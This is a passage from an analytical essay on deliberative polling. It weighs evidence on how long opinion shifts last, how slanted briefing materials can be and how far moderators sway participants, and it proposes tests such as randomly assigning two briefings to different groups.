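These measures also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022, the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Deliberation therefore helped some people form a view, which none of the five measures captures. This omission can matter a good deal when an issue is new or a vote is close. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, by Involve, a British organization that promotes public participation, describes a Danish deliberative poll held in 2000 on joining the euro. Support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to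 43%, while the share on neither side fell from 18% to 1%. Involve also reports that at least 20% of the participants changed their minds more than once during the event. Two surveys cannot detect that a person changed her mind and then changed it back.

### How much opinion has moved in other polls

In Manchester, participants' average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions, and most of the larger changes were toward less punitive views. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on the five-point scale, and support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. The Independent, which had sponsored the event with Channel 4, reported in *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* that the share who thought prison an effective way of preventing crime fell from 57% to 38%. As Hough and Park (2002) also note in *How Malleable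 Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, the shift had limits. Participants still wanted tougher prisons and the return of the death penalty.

With no control group, Luskin and colleagues rely on indirect evidence that the weekend caused these changes. They saw nothing in the news that could explain the changes. They also point to eight regional American polls on electricity supply, which used almost identical questionnaires with different participants and largely different experts, and produced broadly similar results. This similarity is good evidence that the results didn't come from one persuasive speaker or an unusual set of participants. It doesn't rule out panel conditioning, which would have recurred in all eight polls.

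Later polls with control groups suggest that shifts in average opinion, at least, are mostly real. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on the climate and energy edition of America in One Room, in which 962 people deliberated online and 661 controls answered the same questionnaire. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions. On 22 of the 27 most polarized questions, they changed significantly relative to the controls. The controls' combined score on those 27 questions did not move, except for what was probably drift toward the middle among people who had started at the extremes.

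This is compatible with the Meta results. Researchers' reports that controls hardly moved, both there and in Dallas, describe averages, and an average can stay the same while individuals change places, as it did in group B. Control groups are therefore even more important for claims about gross change, convergence or reshuffling than for claims about the average.

A citizens' assembly can supply the same figures only if its organizers choose some survey questions before the members meet. In We the Citizens, a pilot assembly in Ireland in 2011, researchers surveyed members before and after the event, compared them with people who had not attended, and reported significant shifts in opinion. Organizers who ran such surveys alongside the votes could see how far an assembly's recommendations differ from its members' private opinions.

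### Ten months after Dallas

Most of these figures come from surveys that participants completed just before going home. To see whether the changes lasted, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed participants and controls again in July 2020, ten months after the America in One Room weekend in Dallas. Of the 523 participants, 491 answered. The researchers combined the 26 extremely polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column below shows the change that remained after ten months divided by the change over the weekend.

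| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The bottom row understates how much opinion moved over the weekend, because participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy. The largest shift was on immigration, but less than a third of it remained, compared with nearly all of the small shift on health care.

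Even the change that remained may not have been caused by the weekend, since voters in general can drift in the same direction over ten months and end up with similar views. When Fishkin and colleagues compare participants with controls over the whole period, the long-term effects on policy opinions "appear to wash out". In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), an educational video for a general audience, the researchers say participants had mostly returned to their old views after a year, both on policy and in their feelings towards the other party. For policy the interval was ten months, because the later surveys did not repeat those questions.

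In October 2020, a year after the Dallas weekend and shortly before the presidential election, 463 participants and 710 controls said how they intended to vote. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, and controls favoured him by 3.8. The gap is puzzling because the participants' policy opinions had returned to roughly where they began. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether participants had been more inclined to vote for Biden from the start. They fitted a model to the controls that predicted each person's vote from their answers before the weekend, including party, policy views and opinions of both candidates. Applied to the participants, the model predicted most votes well, but it underestimated support for Biden among those whose policy scores had started between 3 and 5.

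Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation produced a civic awakening, which led people in this range to pay more attention to politics and connect their vote to their policy views. The model makes it less likely that a difference in recorded opinions explains the gap, but it can't rule out an unrecorded difference between people willing to fly to Dallas and people who only answered surveys.

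The climate edition had a similar result. A year later, participants who rated climate as the most important issue were about ten points more likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress. Ratings of the importance of crime, which nobody had discussed, showed no such difference between participants and controls. Perhaps the weight people give to an issue when they vote lasts even where their positions on particular proposals fade. But participants rated the issue's importance after deliberating, which may have affected their ratings. The comparison may therefore match participants who had recently come to care about climate with controls who had cared for years.

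### Three months after the Democratic Reform edition

A later online edition of America in One Room dealt with voting and elections, and its results lasted better. About three months afterwards, the organizers went back to the participants, of whom there had been just over 500, and to a control group. The organizers' follow-up study gives these figures:

| Opinion | Before | After | Three months later |
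|---|---|---|---|
| For restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions on release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| For ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| For auditing a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |

About half of the shift remained on voting rights and ranked-choice voting, somewhat less on challenges to voters, and all of it on audits. The organizers describe the changes as largely persistent, which is too strong for the first three. They also chose which results to report. Every policy change in their summary was still significant after three months when they compared participants with controls. Proposals on which opinion had fully reverted would not have met that test, so the average persistence across all the proposals was probably lower. The summary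 does not report how many people answered the third survey. If those who had enjoyed the event were more likely to answer again, opinions would look more durable than they were.

The two editions do not show that opinions about elections last longer than opinions about immigration. The interval was three months in one case and ten in the other, and the Dallas participants lived through a presidential campaign and then a pandemic after the event. Other evidence suggests that fading is common. In *Temporary and lasting*, Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy Schlemmer (2022) found that a year after a deliberative event, participants' changes of opinion had proved temporary on most of the issues.

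### Whether a verdict has to last

Fishkin and colleagues reply that fading does not undermine a deliberative poll as a form of public consultation, because the poll is meant to record what people think when the issues are fresh and they have just engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade, and participants return to their usual company and media and hear one-sided commentary on new events. Their opinions at the end of the weekend can still serve as advice.

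This is right as a point about the definition of an informed verdict. Y(1) is the opinion a person would hold *while* adequately informed, and the definition doesn't require her to stay informed. If she later forgets what she learned and her opinion changes back, that doesn't show her informed opinion was wrong.

However, the reply assumes that participants went back to their old opinions because they lost information or heard only one side. Their closing answers may instead have partly reflected a good mood after a friendly weekend with people they had come to like, and changed back as that mood faded. Participants may also have learned something relevant in the following months. Between September 2019 and July 2020, a pandemic changed the facts about health care, employment and borders, so some of the July opinions may have been better informed than the September ones.

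Evidence about what participants still know can help separate these explanations. Forgetting could explain why they dropped the opinions if they have also forgotten the facts and arguments, but it is a poor explanation if they still remember them. Involve reports that the Danish participants, surveyed three months later, had retained what they learned, including arguments they disagreed with. In Britain, researchers interviewed the Manchester participants again after about ten months and found that their general knowledge of politics had risen. Luskin and colleagues held back the rest of that interview's results for a later paper, so their account doesn't show whether the less punitive opinions also lasted.

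A more direct test would be to send a random half of the participants the briefing materials again ten months after a poll, before the follow-up survey. If that half returned to the opinions they held at the end of the weekend, while the others stayed near their original views, the organizers could fairly conclude that the closing survey had recorded informed opinions and that people had since lost the information behind them. If rereading the materials made no difference, the organizers could invite some participants to discuss the issue again, this time with strangers. Opinions that came back only then would depend on discussion as well as on facts. If they didn't come back at all, and nothing relevant had changed in the meantime, the closing survey would look more like a record of one weekend than of what participants thought on reflection.

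## Briefing materials and experts: their influence and how to test it

If participants went back to their closing opinions after rereading the briefing, that would show that the opinions depended on what they had read, but not that the briefing was fair. Any slant in the briefing or the choice of experts biases the estimate of V. A larger sample would not remove this bias, and neither would a control group, since its members usually never see the materials.

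Critics on the right and the left have suspected such a slant. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote the American judge Richard Posner, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class" behind the enthusiasm for deliberation. They also quote the economist Dean Baker, who criticized the discussion materials for a set of 2010 budget forums and called the forums a "propaganda exercise".

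### How Texas utilities briefed their customers

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities serving Texas held the regional polls mentioned earlier, on how to meet future demand for power. The state required them to consult the public, and the results had some influence. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that both the utilities and their regulators became more committed to renewable energy afterwards. In 1999, the Texas legislature required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Companies and campaigners therefore had good reason to read the briefings closely.

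Each poll had an advisory committee that approved the questionnaire, the briefing, the expert panels and the plan for the event. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) lists consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users among the groups represented. Members didn't have to agree on what the company should do, but every viewpoint had to appear. An environmentalist could therefore approve a text full of arguments she thought wrong, as long as it also included her own.

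*Educated Opinions* (Jones, 1997) describes how the briefing materials were drafted for the first three polls, which subsidiaries of the Central and South West Corporation held in 1996. The planners settled on four options: help customers use less electricity, buy power from another company, build a fossil fuel plant, or build wind and solar plants. The materials set out the advantages and disadvantages for cost, the environment, the local economy and the reliability of supply. On cost, they explained that some customers just want the lowest price, others worry about future fuel prices, and others would count damage to health and the environment, which left participants to decide what should count as a cost.

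The drafters rewrote the text several times. The first poll took three months to prepare and the next two took two months each. The final materials were a 16-page newspaper and a 17-minute video. Every committee member accepted them as fair, though the members still disagreed about energy.

Many committee members also sat on the expert panels. Participants therefore heard from well-informed advocates, but any argument the committee had overlooked in the briefing text was also unlikely to come up in the experts' answers. Across the eight polls, 231 experts appeared. Of these, 141 appeared only once and none appeared at all eight, so the polls' similar results are evidence against the influence of any one speaker.

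The similar results are a much weaker answer to worries about the briefing. The first three polls had the same parent company, the same four options and nearly identical questionnaires, and the committees in all the polls drew on the same kinds of organization. Any slant those organizations shared would have appeared in every poll.

These accounts also come from people close to the polls. Jones worked for the parent company, Luskin and Fishkin supervised the research, and The Texas Tribune (2013) describes Lehr as a lawyer who helped organize the sessions. Their accounts are reliable about the procedure, but less reliable about how hard anyone had to fight over the wording.

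### How a balanced text can steer

Participants can only choose among the proposals they are given, so whoever draws up the list influences the result. The first Texas polls combined natural gas, coal and lignite into a single option. Where a poll offered gas and coal separately, participants preferred gas. Someone who liked gas but disliked coal couldn't say so when the two were combined, and may have given fossil fuels as a whole a lower rating. That could happen even if every argument about fossil fuels in the newspaper was accurate and had a fair reply.

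Omissions are harder to spot. Nuclear power was not among the four options, possibly because the first company needed the electricity between 1999 and 2001, too soon for anyone to build a nuclear plant. But a customer reading the newspaper had no way to tell whether it was left out for a good reason or because leaving it out was convenient.

Organizers can also ask about a topic they barely covered. The first three Texas polls included questions on deregulating the electricity industry, although the briefings, discussions and panels said little about it. Support for deregulation fell. By the time of the other five polls, deregulation had become a serious political issue, and the organizers covered it directly. Support then rose in some polls and fell in others, but most of these changes could have been due to chance. The polls also differed in region and year, so comparing them is not a controlled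 experiment. Still, the early drop seems to be a by-product of learning about other topics, and an analyst with only the 1996 results would have reported it as the informed view of deregulation.

A briefing also has to treat some facts as settled. Before deliberating, more than half of the Texans wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first. Luskin and colleagues report that participants then learned that using it on a large scale would be very costly and might make supply less reliable. Afterwards, fewer put it first, although the share willing to pay extra for it rose from 52% to 84%. Yet Lehr and colleagues report that by 1999, bids for new renewable projects in Texas were competitive with fossil fuel plants. Both claims may be true, because the best wind sites are cheaper to develop than the average one. But the participants' ranking depended partly on costs that were changing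 quickly, and a briefing that gave a range of cost forecasts might have produced a different one.

Finally, the paired arguments may differ in strength. Suppose a briefing on a congestion charge gives one argument for it, that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, and one against it, that many drivers find such charges unfair. Both are true and equally long, but only the first offers evidence. The opponents could have pointed out that a cleaner who starts work before the first bus would lose a tenth of her pay. A committee can easily count arguments, but to judge their strength it needs members who know the best case for each side and will insist on including it. This is the main reason to give opponents a seat. People whose view isn't represented by any organization don't get this help.

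### Which stage moves opinion

A flawed briefing does the most harm if people make up their minds while reading it. To find out when people decide, researchers have to measure opinions partway through the poll, and few have. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* cites two experiments that separate the parts of a deliberative poll, one in Tanzania that Sandefur and colleagues published in 2022 and an earlier one in New Haven, Connecticut.

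*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes the New Haven poll, held over a weekend in March 2002. In it, 132 residents of the city and surrounding towns considered whether to expand the airport's passenger service and whether towns should share the property taxes they collect from new businesses. Everyone who agreed to come received a briefing on both issues. The researchers then randomly chose eight small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, while eight others did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues. Participants answered the poll's questions by telephone before the event, on paper after the Saturday morning session, and on paper again at the end.

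At the Saturday midpoint, all participants had received the same invitation and briefing and had the same chance to talk at home. They differed only in which issue they had discussed on site. Opinions in the table run from −1 to 1, where a higher score means a stronger preference for expanding the airport's service over ending it, or for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control.

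| Issue and group | Before | Saturday midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport: discussed it first | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Airport: discussed it second | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
| Tax sharing: discussed it first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Tax sharing: discussed it second | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |

Opinion on tax sharing moved when people discussed it. The groups that discussed tax sharing first had moved by 0.313 at the midpoint, while the other groups had not moved. Those groups moved by 0.318 after they discussed it.

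The airport results are less clear. Support for expansion fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed it and by 0.085 among people who hadn't. Farrar and colleagues may be right to conclude that most of the change happened before the weekend, as participants read the briefing and talked to friends and family, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the groups is 0.083, with a margin of error of about 0.19, so the session may have had no effect or quite a large one. The fall of 0.085 could be chance. Without a control group, we also can't rule out the effects of switching from telephone to paper, or of the 13 articles about the airport that the main local newspaper published in the two months before the event.

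J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, attributes most of the change in attitudes on tax sharing to the deliberations rather than the briefing. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the briefing was harmless. Among people who had not yet discussed tax sharing, the share of correct answers to two factual questions about it had risen only from 27% to 34% by the midpoint, compared with a rise from 24% to 64% among those who had discussed it. The people still waiting had apparently learned little from the briefing, perhaps because they hadn't read the part on tax sharing, in which case it could not have influenced them.

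The briefing materials could influence people again during the sessions, because moderators try to make sure that each group considers all the arguments in them. In New Haven, every session included both small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts. Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the panels and the small groups.

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a different conclusion in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), a study of an Australian citizens' jury (similar to a citizens' assembly, but smaller). The jurors' views changed more while they took in information than during the formal discussion that followed. The apparent conflict with the tax-sharing result may arise because the two studies divide the process differently. Jurors typically hear witnesses during the information stage, whereas the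 New Haven participants questioned experts as part of the deliberation. Both results would make sense if opinions changed mainly when people listened to experts, but neither study tests that directly, and a single jury is too small to settle it.

The studies suggest that opinion can move early or late, depending on the issue and the format. When it moves early, the briefing has more influence because people settle on a view before anyone has challenged what they read. A bus driver in the group might later correct an error about timetables, or an expert might supply a missing argument, but to take this into account, participants would have to revise a view they had already formed.

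The familiarity of the issue probably matters too. In the year before the New Haven poll, the local newspaper published 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. A note to the published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), compares seven deliberative polls and reports a correlation of −0.61 between how much participants knew at the start and how far average opinion moved. Briefing writers therefore have the most room to influence participants on obscure issues, because participants know little about them beforehand. These are also the issues on which a deliberative poll is most useful.

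The New Haven design is also relevant to Railton's doubt about whether the order in which people correct their beliefs matters. The two sets of groups took the issues in opposite orders and ended almost level on tax sharing, at 0.250 and 0.232. They ended further apart on the airport, but chance could explain that gap. So the order of whole topics may not matter much, although the experiment didn't vary the order of the arguments within a topic.

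### Looking for a common direction across polls

If organizers tend to slant their materials the same way, the results of many polls should lean that way too. Gastil and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how far each statement expressed five values: liberalism, cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders), sustainability, egalitarianism and collectivism. The researchers correlated these ratings with the change in support for each statement. If cosmopolitan statements gained support and nationalist ones lost it, the correlation for cosmopolitanism would be positive.

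The correlation for liberalism was 0.02, so there was no sign of a general drift to the left or right. It was 0.21 for cosmopolitanism (p = 0.04), 0.17 for egalitarianism (p = 0.09) and −0.13 for sustainability, which was not significant. Gastil and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.11 for collectivism with a p-value of 0.09, but with 65 statements a correlation that small would have a p-value of about 0.19, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. The correlations were stronger among the 25 statements that make factual claims, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism.

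This is slight evidence of a common direction. Because the study tested five values, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for cosmopolitanism nearly one time in five. The 65 statements are also not fully independent, since 12 of them concern Britain's or Denmark's place in Europe, and just two or three events could account for much of the pattern. The data left out statements on which opinion had not changed significantly, and including them would probably weaken the correlations. Gastil and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

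Even a strong pattern would have two possible explanations. One of the Danish statements was that joining the single currency weakens the country's welfare system. Agreement with it might fall during a poll because participants learned that it was false, or because they were misled about a true claim, and the survey result would be the same. An accurate briefing will also move people in a consistent direction if the public starts out mistaken in a consistent direction, perhaps because the news covers foreign countries mainly when something goes wrong there.

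The climate edition of America in One Room presents the same puzzle on a larger scale. Opinion moved on nearly every question, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The organizers report in a Stanford question-and-answer sheet that, on a first analysis, all 104 small groups moved in broadly the same direction. That is unlikely to have happened by chance, so the cause was probably something all the groups shared, which could be the briefing and the experts or the evidence about the climate itself.

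Some of the change in opinion was clearly learning. More participants, especially Republicans, came to accept that human activity is changing the climate. When a question has a known answer, as this one does, researchers can check whether people moved towards it. They can't do that for whether the United States should stop selling petrol cars by 2035, because reasonable people can accept all the climate science and still disagree.

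Finding no common direction across polls would not show that any particular briefing is unbiased. If one poll's materials lean left and another's lean right, the biases cancel out in the average, but both polls still give wrong estimates of what their participants would think on reflection.

### What approval and ratings can show

Organizers respond to the charge of bias by saying that people with opposing views approved the materials and that participants thought well of them. The organizers of the climate poll say that experts with different points of view vetted the briefing, that speakers from the oil and gas industry sat on the panels, and that "the proof is in the evaluations".

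Approval by opponents is the better evidence. An oil company's representative, for example, knows which arguments a text should contain, has a reason to complain if they are missing, and signs before anyone knows the results. But approval doesn't rule out an assumption that all the members share, and it means less if the strongest critics declined to join or weren't invited.

Participants' ratings are weaker evidence of balance than the organizers suggest. After the climate event, 83% of participants, including 88% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, said that the briefing had been valuable in clarifying their positions, but a text can be valuable and still lean to one side. More relevantly, 70% agreed that the online platform had tried to make sure that the group considered opposing arguments. The organizers also asked whether each part of the event was balanced. That is the right question,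 but participants can judge only the arguments they have met. Someone who never hears the best case against a proposal won't notice that it is missing, and a skilful writer who wants to persuade will take care to sound fair.

Among Democrats, 87% found the sessions with experts valuable, compared with only 67% of Republicans, whose views changed the most. The gap could reflect a slant in the sessions, but people may also give lower ratings because they dislike hearing that they were wrong. Organizers should report ratings by party, because an average of 77% would have hidden this gap.

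### Two briefings assigned at random

A more direct test is to vary the briefing. The organizers would settle the questionnaire first, then commission two teams to each write a briefing for it. Each team would have the same length limit and its own advisory committee of people from opposing sides of the issue, and neither would see the other's draft. The organizers would randomly assign half of the small groups to briefing A and the rest to briefing B. They have to randomize groups rather than individuals, because members of a group will tell one another what they have read. The same experts would answer questions from the A groups and the B groups in separate sessions, so that a question based on one briefing wouldn't expose readers of the other to its points. The moderators should be able to guide a discussion of either briefing without knowing which one the organizers expect to be more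 persuasive.

Suppose 600 people discuss the congestion charge in 50 groups of 12, and afterwards 60% of those given briefing A support it, compared with 52% of those given briefing B. If these were 600 separate interviews, the margin of error on the eight-point gap would be about eight points. But group members influence one another, and with the correlation of 0.05 used earlier for Dallas, the margin rises to about ten points, so the gap could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 2,400 participants, or fewer after adjusting for each person's first answer.

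If a test of that size found almost no gap, the organizers could say the result doesn't depend on which of the two teams wrote the text. They would still have to consider what the teams had in common. For example, both worked from the same list of proposals, so the test wouldn't show the effect of grouping gas with coal. Letting each team add two or three options of its own would help address this.

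A clear gap between the two halves' answers would show that the wording or content of the briefing matters, but not which text is at fault. After the first closing survey, the organizers could swap the texts, so that the A groups read briefing B and the B groups read briefing A. Everyone would then discuss the issue again and answer the questions a third time. If the answers converged, the gap probably came from facts or arguments that only one text contained, and the organizers could compare the texts to find them. If the gap remained, it would be more likely that people had held on to whatever they read first.

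The swap also lets participants rate the first text again after they have read both and know what it left out. If the readers of briefing A called it balanced on Saturday and one-sided on Sunday, their Saturday rating was weak evidence that it was balanced.

Farrar and colleagues object that experiments of this kind can give some participants a worse version of the event, which leaves fewer people from whom to estimate informed opinion and weakens the public consultation. They preferred their own design because everyone eventually discussed both issues. The two-briefing test largely avoids this problem because both texts have passed the usual checks and, with the swap, everyone eventually reads both. Its main drawback is the need for a second briefing and an extra day.

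The test would also improve how organizers report uncertainty. An ordinary margin of error accounts for chance in the selection of participants but not in the choice of briefing writers. In the example, average support is 56%, and the usual formula for 600 people gives a standard error of two points. Treating the two texts as a sample of all possible fair briefings gives a standard error of half the gap in support between them, or four points. An estimate from two texts is very rough, and five or six would be much better, but even two can show whether the usual margin is far too narrow.

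The gap might persist even after everyone had read both texts and neither committee could find a fault in either. In that case, the question "What would people think if they were adequately informed?" might not have a single answer for the congestion charge, because two adequate ways of informing people produce different results. An honest report would then give a range, from 52% to 60%.

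## Moderators and group pressure

Two groups can read the same fair briefing and still have very different discussions. In most deliberative polls, a moderator decides who speaks next, when to change the subject and what to do when someone talks for too long. Participants may also follow one another, either because the arguments are good or because disagreeing is uncomfortable.

### What moderators may do

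Under Stanford's one-page guidelines, which Gelauff and colleagues summarize, moderators should not express opinions, take a show of hands, add outside information or press for consensus. They should not even correct a false statement, so it stands until another participant or an expert challenges it. They should encourage everyone to talk, make sure the group hears opinions on both sides, keep the discussion civil, and otherwise intervene as little as possible.

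Following these rules still takes judgement. If nobody has made the case against a congestion charge, the moderator has to notice and choose someone to ask for it. A moderator who likes the charge may sincerely believe that its opponents have had enough time to speak after two minutes. In Dallas, a group of 13 had about ten minutes for each proposal, or 46 seconds per person, so a few decisions about who spoke next could determine most of what the group heard.

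Some moderators outside academic polls have gone much further. In 2009, one of the two researchers who ran the experiment described next attended the weekly meetings of a council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help set the city's budget. He saw moderators interrupt, shout, and warn that people who criticized the city government would get no money for their projects.

### Three scripted remarks

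Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested how much a moderator could change with far gentler methods. In autumn 2007, 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale voted on their own course requirements. They chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper, and between a final exam on the whole course and a midterm followed by a final on the rest. The majority's choice bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

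The researchers randomly divided the students into 24 groups of four to six. Everyone first recorded their preferences confidentially. Each group then discussed the papers for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, and did the same for the exams. Twelve graduate students moderated. For each discussion, the researchers randomly gave the moderator either a neutral script or one supporting a particular option. Moderators given an option to support made three short statements for it, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. They also nodded when students agreed with them and shook their heads when students disagreed. Otherwise they kept out of the argument, and they later complained that the script had made them feel paralysed.

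These are the results for the papers, worked out from the percentages that the researchers report:

| Moderator's script | Students | Preferred the long paper beforehand | Voted for the long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| For three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |

The long paper won 17% of the vote under neutral moderators and 38% under moderators who argued for it. On the exam question, the midterm option won 94% under neutral moderators and 74% when the moderator argued against it. Most students agreed from the start on both questions, so the moderators did not change either outcome. A shift of 20 points would have decided the vote on an evenly divided question.

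*Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), an earlier version of the study, combines the two votes and counts how many students departed from their first preference. Under neutral moderators, 15 of 90 did, compared with 25 of 66 when the moderator argued for a different option and none of 58 when the moderator supported the student's first preference. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because it includes students who started out indifferent. They had to change to pick a side, and they could be counted only in the first two groups. Without them, 4 of 39 students changed their preference about the papers under neutral moderators, compared with 8 of 29 when the moderator argued for the other option.

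The size of the effect is uncertain. The usual formula gives the 20-point gap on the papers a margin of error of about 20 points. Spada and Vreeland do not allow for group members' influence on one another, and doing so would widen the margin. The direction is more certain, since the effect appeared on both questions and remained when the researchers accounted for the students' first preferences.

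Rules about turn-taking also seemed to matter. In some randomly chosen groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak, and each turn had a time limit. In the discussion of papers, these rules raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, whatever the moderator's script. They had no significant effect on the exam vote, so the first result may be due to chance. If it is real, organizers can change an outcome by deciding how people take turns.

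### How far this applies to trained moderators

Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators have more influence elsewhere than they did in this experiment. The students understood the choice and cared about it, which usually makes people harder to persuade, and the moderators had only three scripted remarks. On the other hand, the moderators were graduate students offering undergraduates a "little tip from my experience" about coursework, a claim to expertise that a moderator in a poll on immigration doesn't have.

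The scripts also combined an endorsement with reasons. Students in the long-paper groups heard that their professor would let them use the short paper as a draft of the long one. The professor had already given the whole class the information in the scripts, but hearing it again gave anyone who had forgotten it a good reason to reconsider. A moderator who supplies a missing argument may bring people closer to an informed verdict, but these moderators supplied arguments for only one side.

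The biggest difference from the Yale experiment is that organizers of deliberative polls train moderators to stay neutral. The experiment shows what can happen when moderators aren't neutral, but not how often trained moderators fail to be. Spada and Vreeland cite two relevant studies. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where organizers randomly assigned moderators to groups. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and participants' opinions moved towards those of their moderators. However, these moderators were community leaders and public officials, and the researchers didn't ask for their preferences until a week afterwards. Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared passive with more active moderators, all of whom kept their views to themselves, and found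 no robust difference in participants' policy opinions. Together, these studies suggest that a moderator's opinions are more likely to sway participants than an active style is.

A moderator's preference for agreement could be harder to notice. Many professional moderators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the event. Spada and Vreeland suggest that such moderators may unintentionally steer groups away from polarization. This could help explain why laboratory groups, which usually have no moderator, tend to become more extreme while groups in deliberative polls do not.

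### Do groups go to extremes?

The best-known warning about such groups comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000), who argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, which psychologists call *group polarization*. One of his examples, in *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, is a jury deciding how much a company should pay for injuring a child. If the median award the jurors privately favor is $1 million, he expects the jury to settle on more.

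He gives two main reasons. The first is that a group that leans one way has more arguments for that side. Suppose nine of twelve people oppose a congestion charge, and each of the twelve knows two different arguments for their own side. The group then has 18 arguments against the charge and six for it, so a mild opponent who arrived with two reasons can leave with many more. The second reason is reputation. People want the group to think well of them, so they adjust what they say once they see what most others think, and those who know something that weakens the majority's case keep it to themselves.

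This argument assumes that the group already leans one way, that its members supply most of the arguments, and that they can see and care about each other's positions. A deliberative poll weakens each condition. Organizers mix people at random, provide a briefing and experts with opposing views, and let everyone answer in private. Sunstein himself thought that features like these could explain why such polls behave differently. But random mixing doesn't remove a lean that the whole population shares. Four in five of the Yale students initially preferred short papers, so random assignment was bound to produce mostly groups that leaned that way.

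Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls:

- **Homogenization:** opinions within the group become less spread out.
- **Polarization:** the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale.
- **Domination:** the group's average moves towards the initial opinions of its socially advantaged members, such as the better educated.

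Suppose a group rates the congestion charge 6 out of 10 on average, with its graduates at 7 and everyone else at 5. If discussion raises the average to 6.5, the change counts as both polarization and domination under these definitions. But the average might have risen because the arguments for the charge were better, so a single case can't show that anyone gave in to pressure. If Sunstein's account applied to deliberative polls, groups would move towards the nearer extreme much more often than away from it. Luskin and colleagues therefore looked at the overall pattern in 2,601 cases, each pairing one group with one issue.

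They found no strong or regular distortion of any of the three kinds. Opinions within groups became very slightly more alike. Averages tended to move slightly away from the nearer extreme and from the opinions of advantaged members. This is good evidence against the view that discussion by itself drives people to extremes, even though two of the four researchers, Fishkin and Luskin, had developed and promoted the method they were testing. It is weaker evidence about who does the talking. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), whom Spada and Vreeland cite, found that women had much less voice in discussions where they were few, unless the group had to decide unanimously. Men could take up most of the time in such a group without moving its average towards their own opinions.

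An overall pattern can also hide pressure within groups. If half the groups talk themselves into the congestion charge and the other half talk themselves out of it, the average hardly moves. This widens the margin of error in an estimate of V but doesn't bias it, because the errors roughly cancel. Pressure biases the estimate when it pushes most groups the same way. In either case, pressure matters for the individual participant, because her final opinion may depend on which group she happened to join.

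Sunstein's conditions may also help explain why laboratory groups polarize more often than groups in deliberative polls. A few like-minded students talking freely in a laboratory meet most of them, while strangers in moderated discussions over a weekend meet few. General claims about how discussion affects opinion are therefore not much use to an organizer, who needs evidence from groups composed and run like her own.

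### Software in place of a moderator

Organizers can avoid the influence of a moderator's opinions by using software to run the discussion. Stanford's online platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025, does this for video discussions in groups that ideally have 8 to 15 people. Microphones stay off until a participant clicks a button to speak. She then has 45 seconds, while anyone else who wants to speak joins a queue that everyone can see. When she finishes, she can rejoin the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask for a clarification, and this pauses the speaker's clock.

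The software also prompts people who are quiet. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a message inviting them to speak. Someone who has said nothing for about three minutes gets a private message, whereas a human moderator can't easily encourage one person without the whole room noticing. Some of the software's messages include the briefing argument the group has discussed least.

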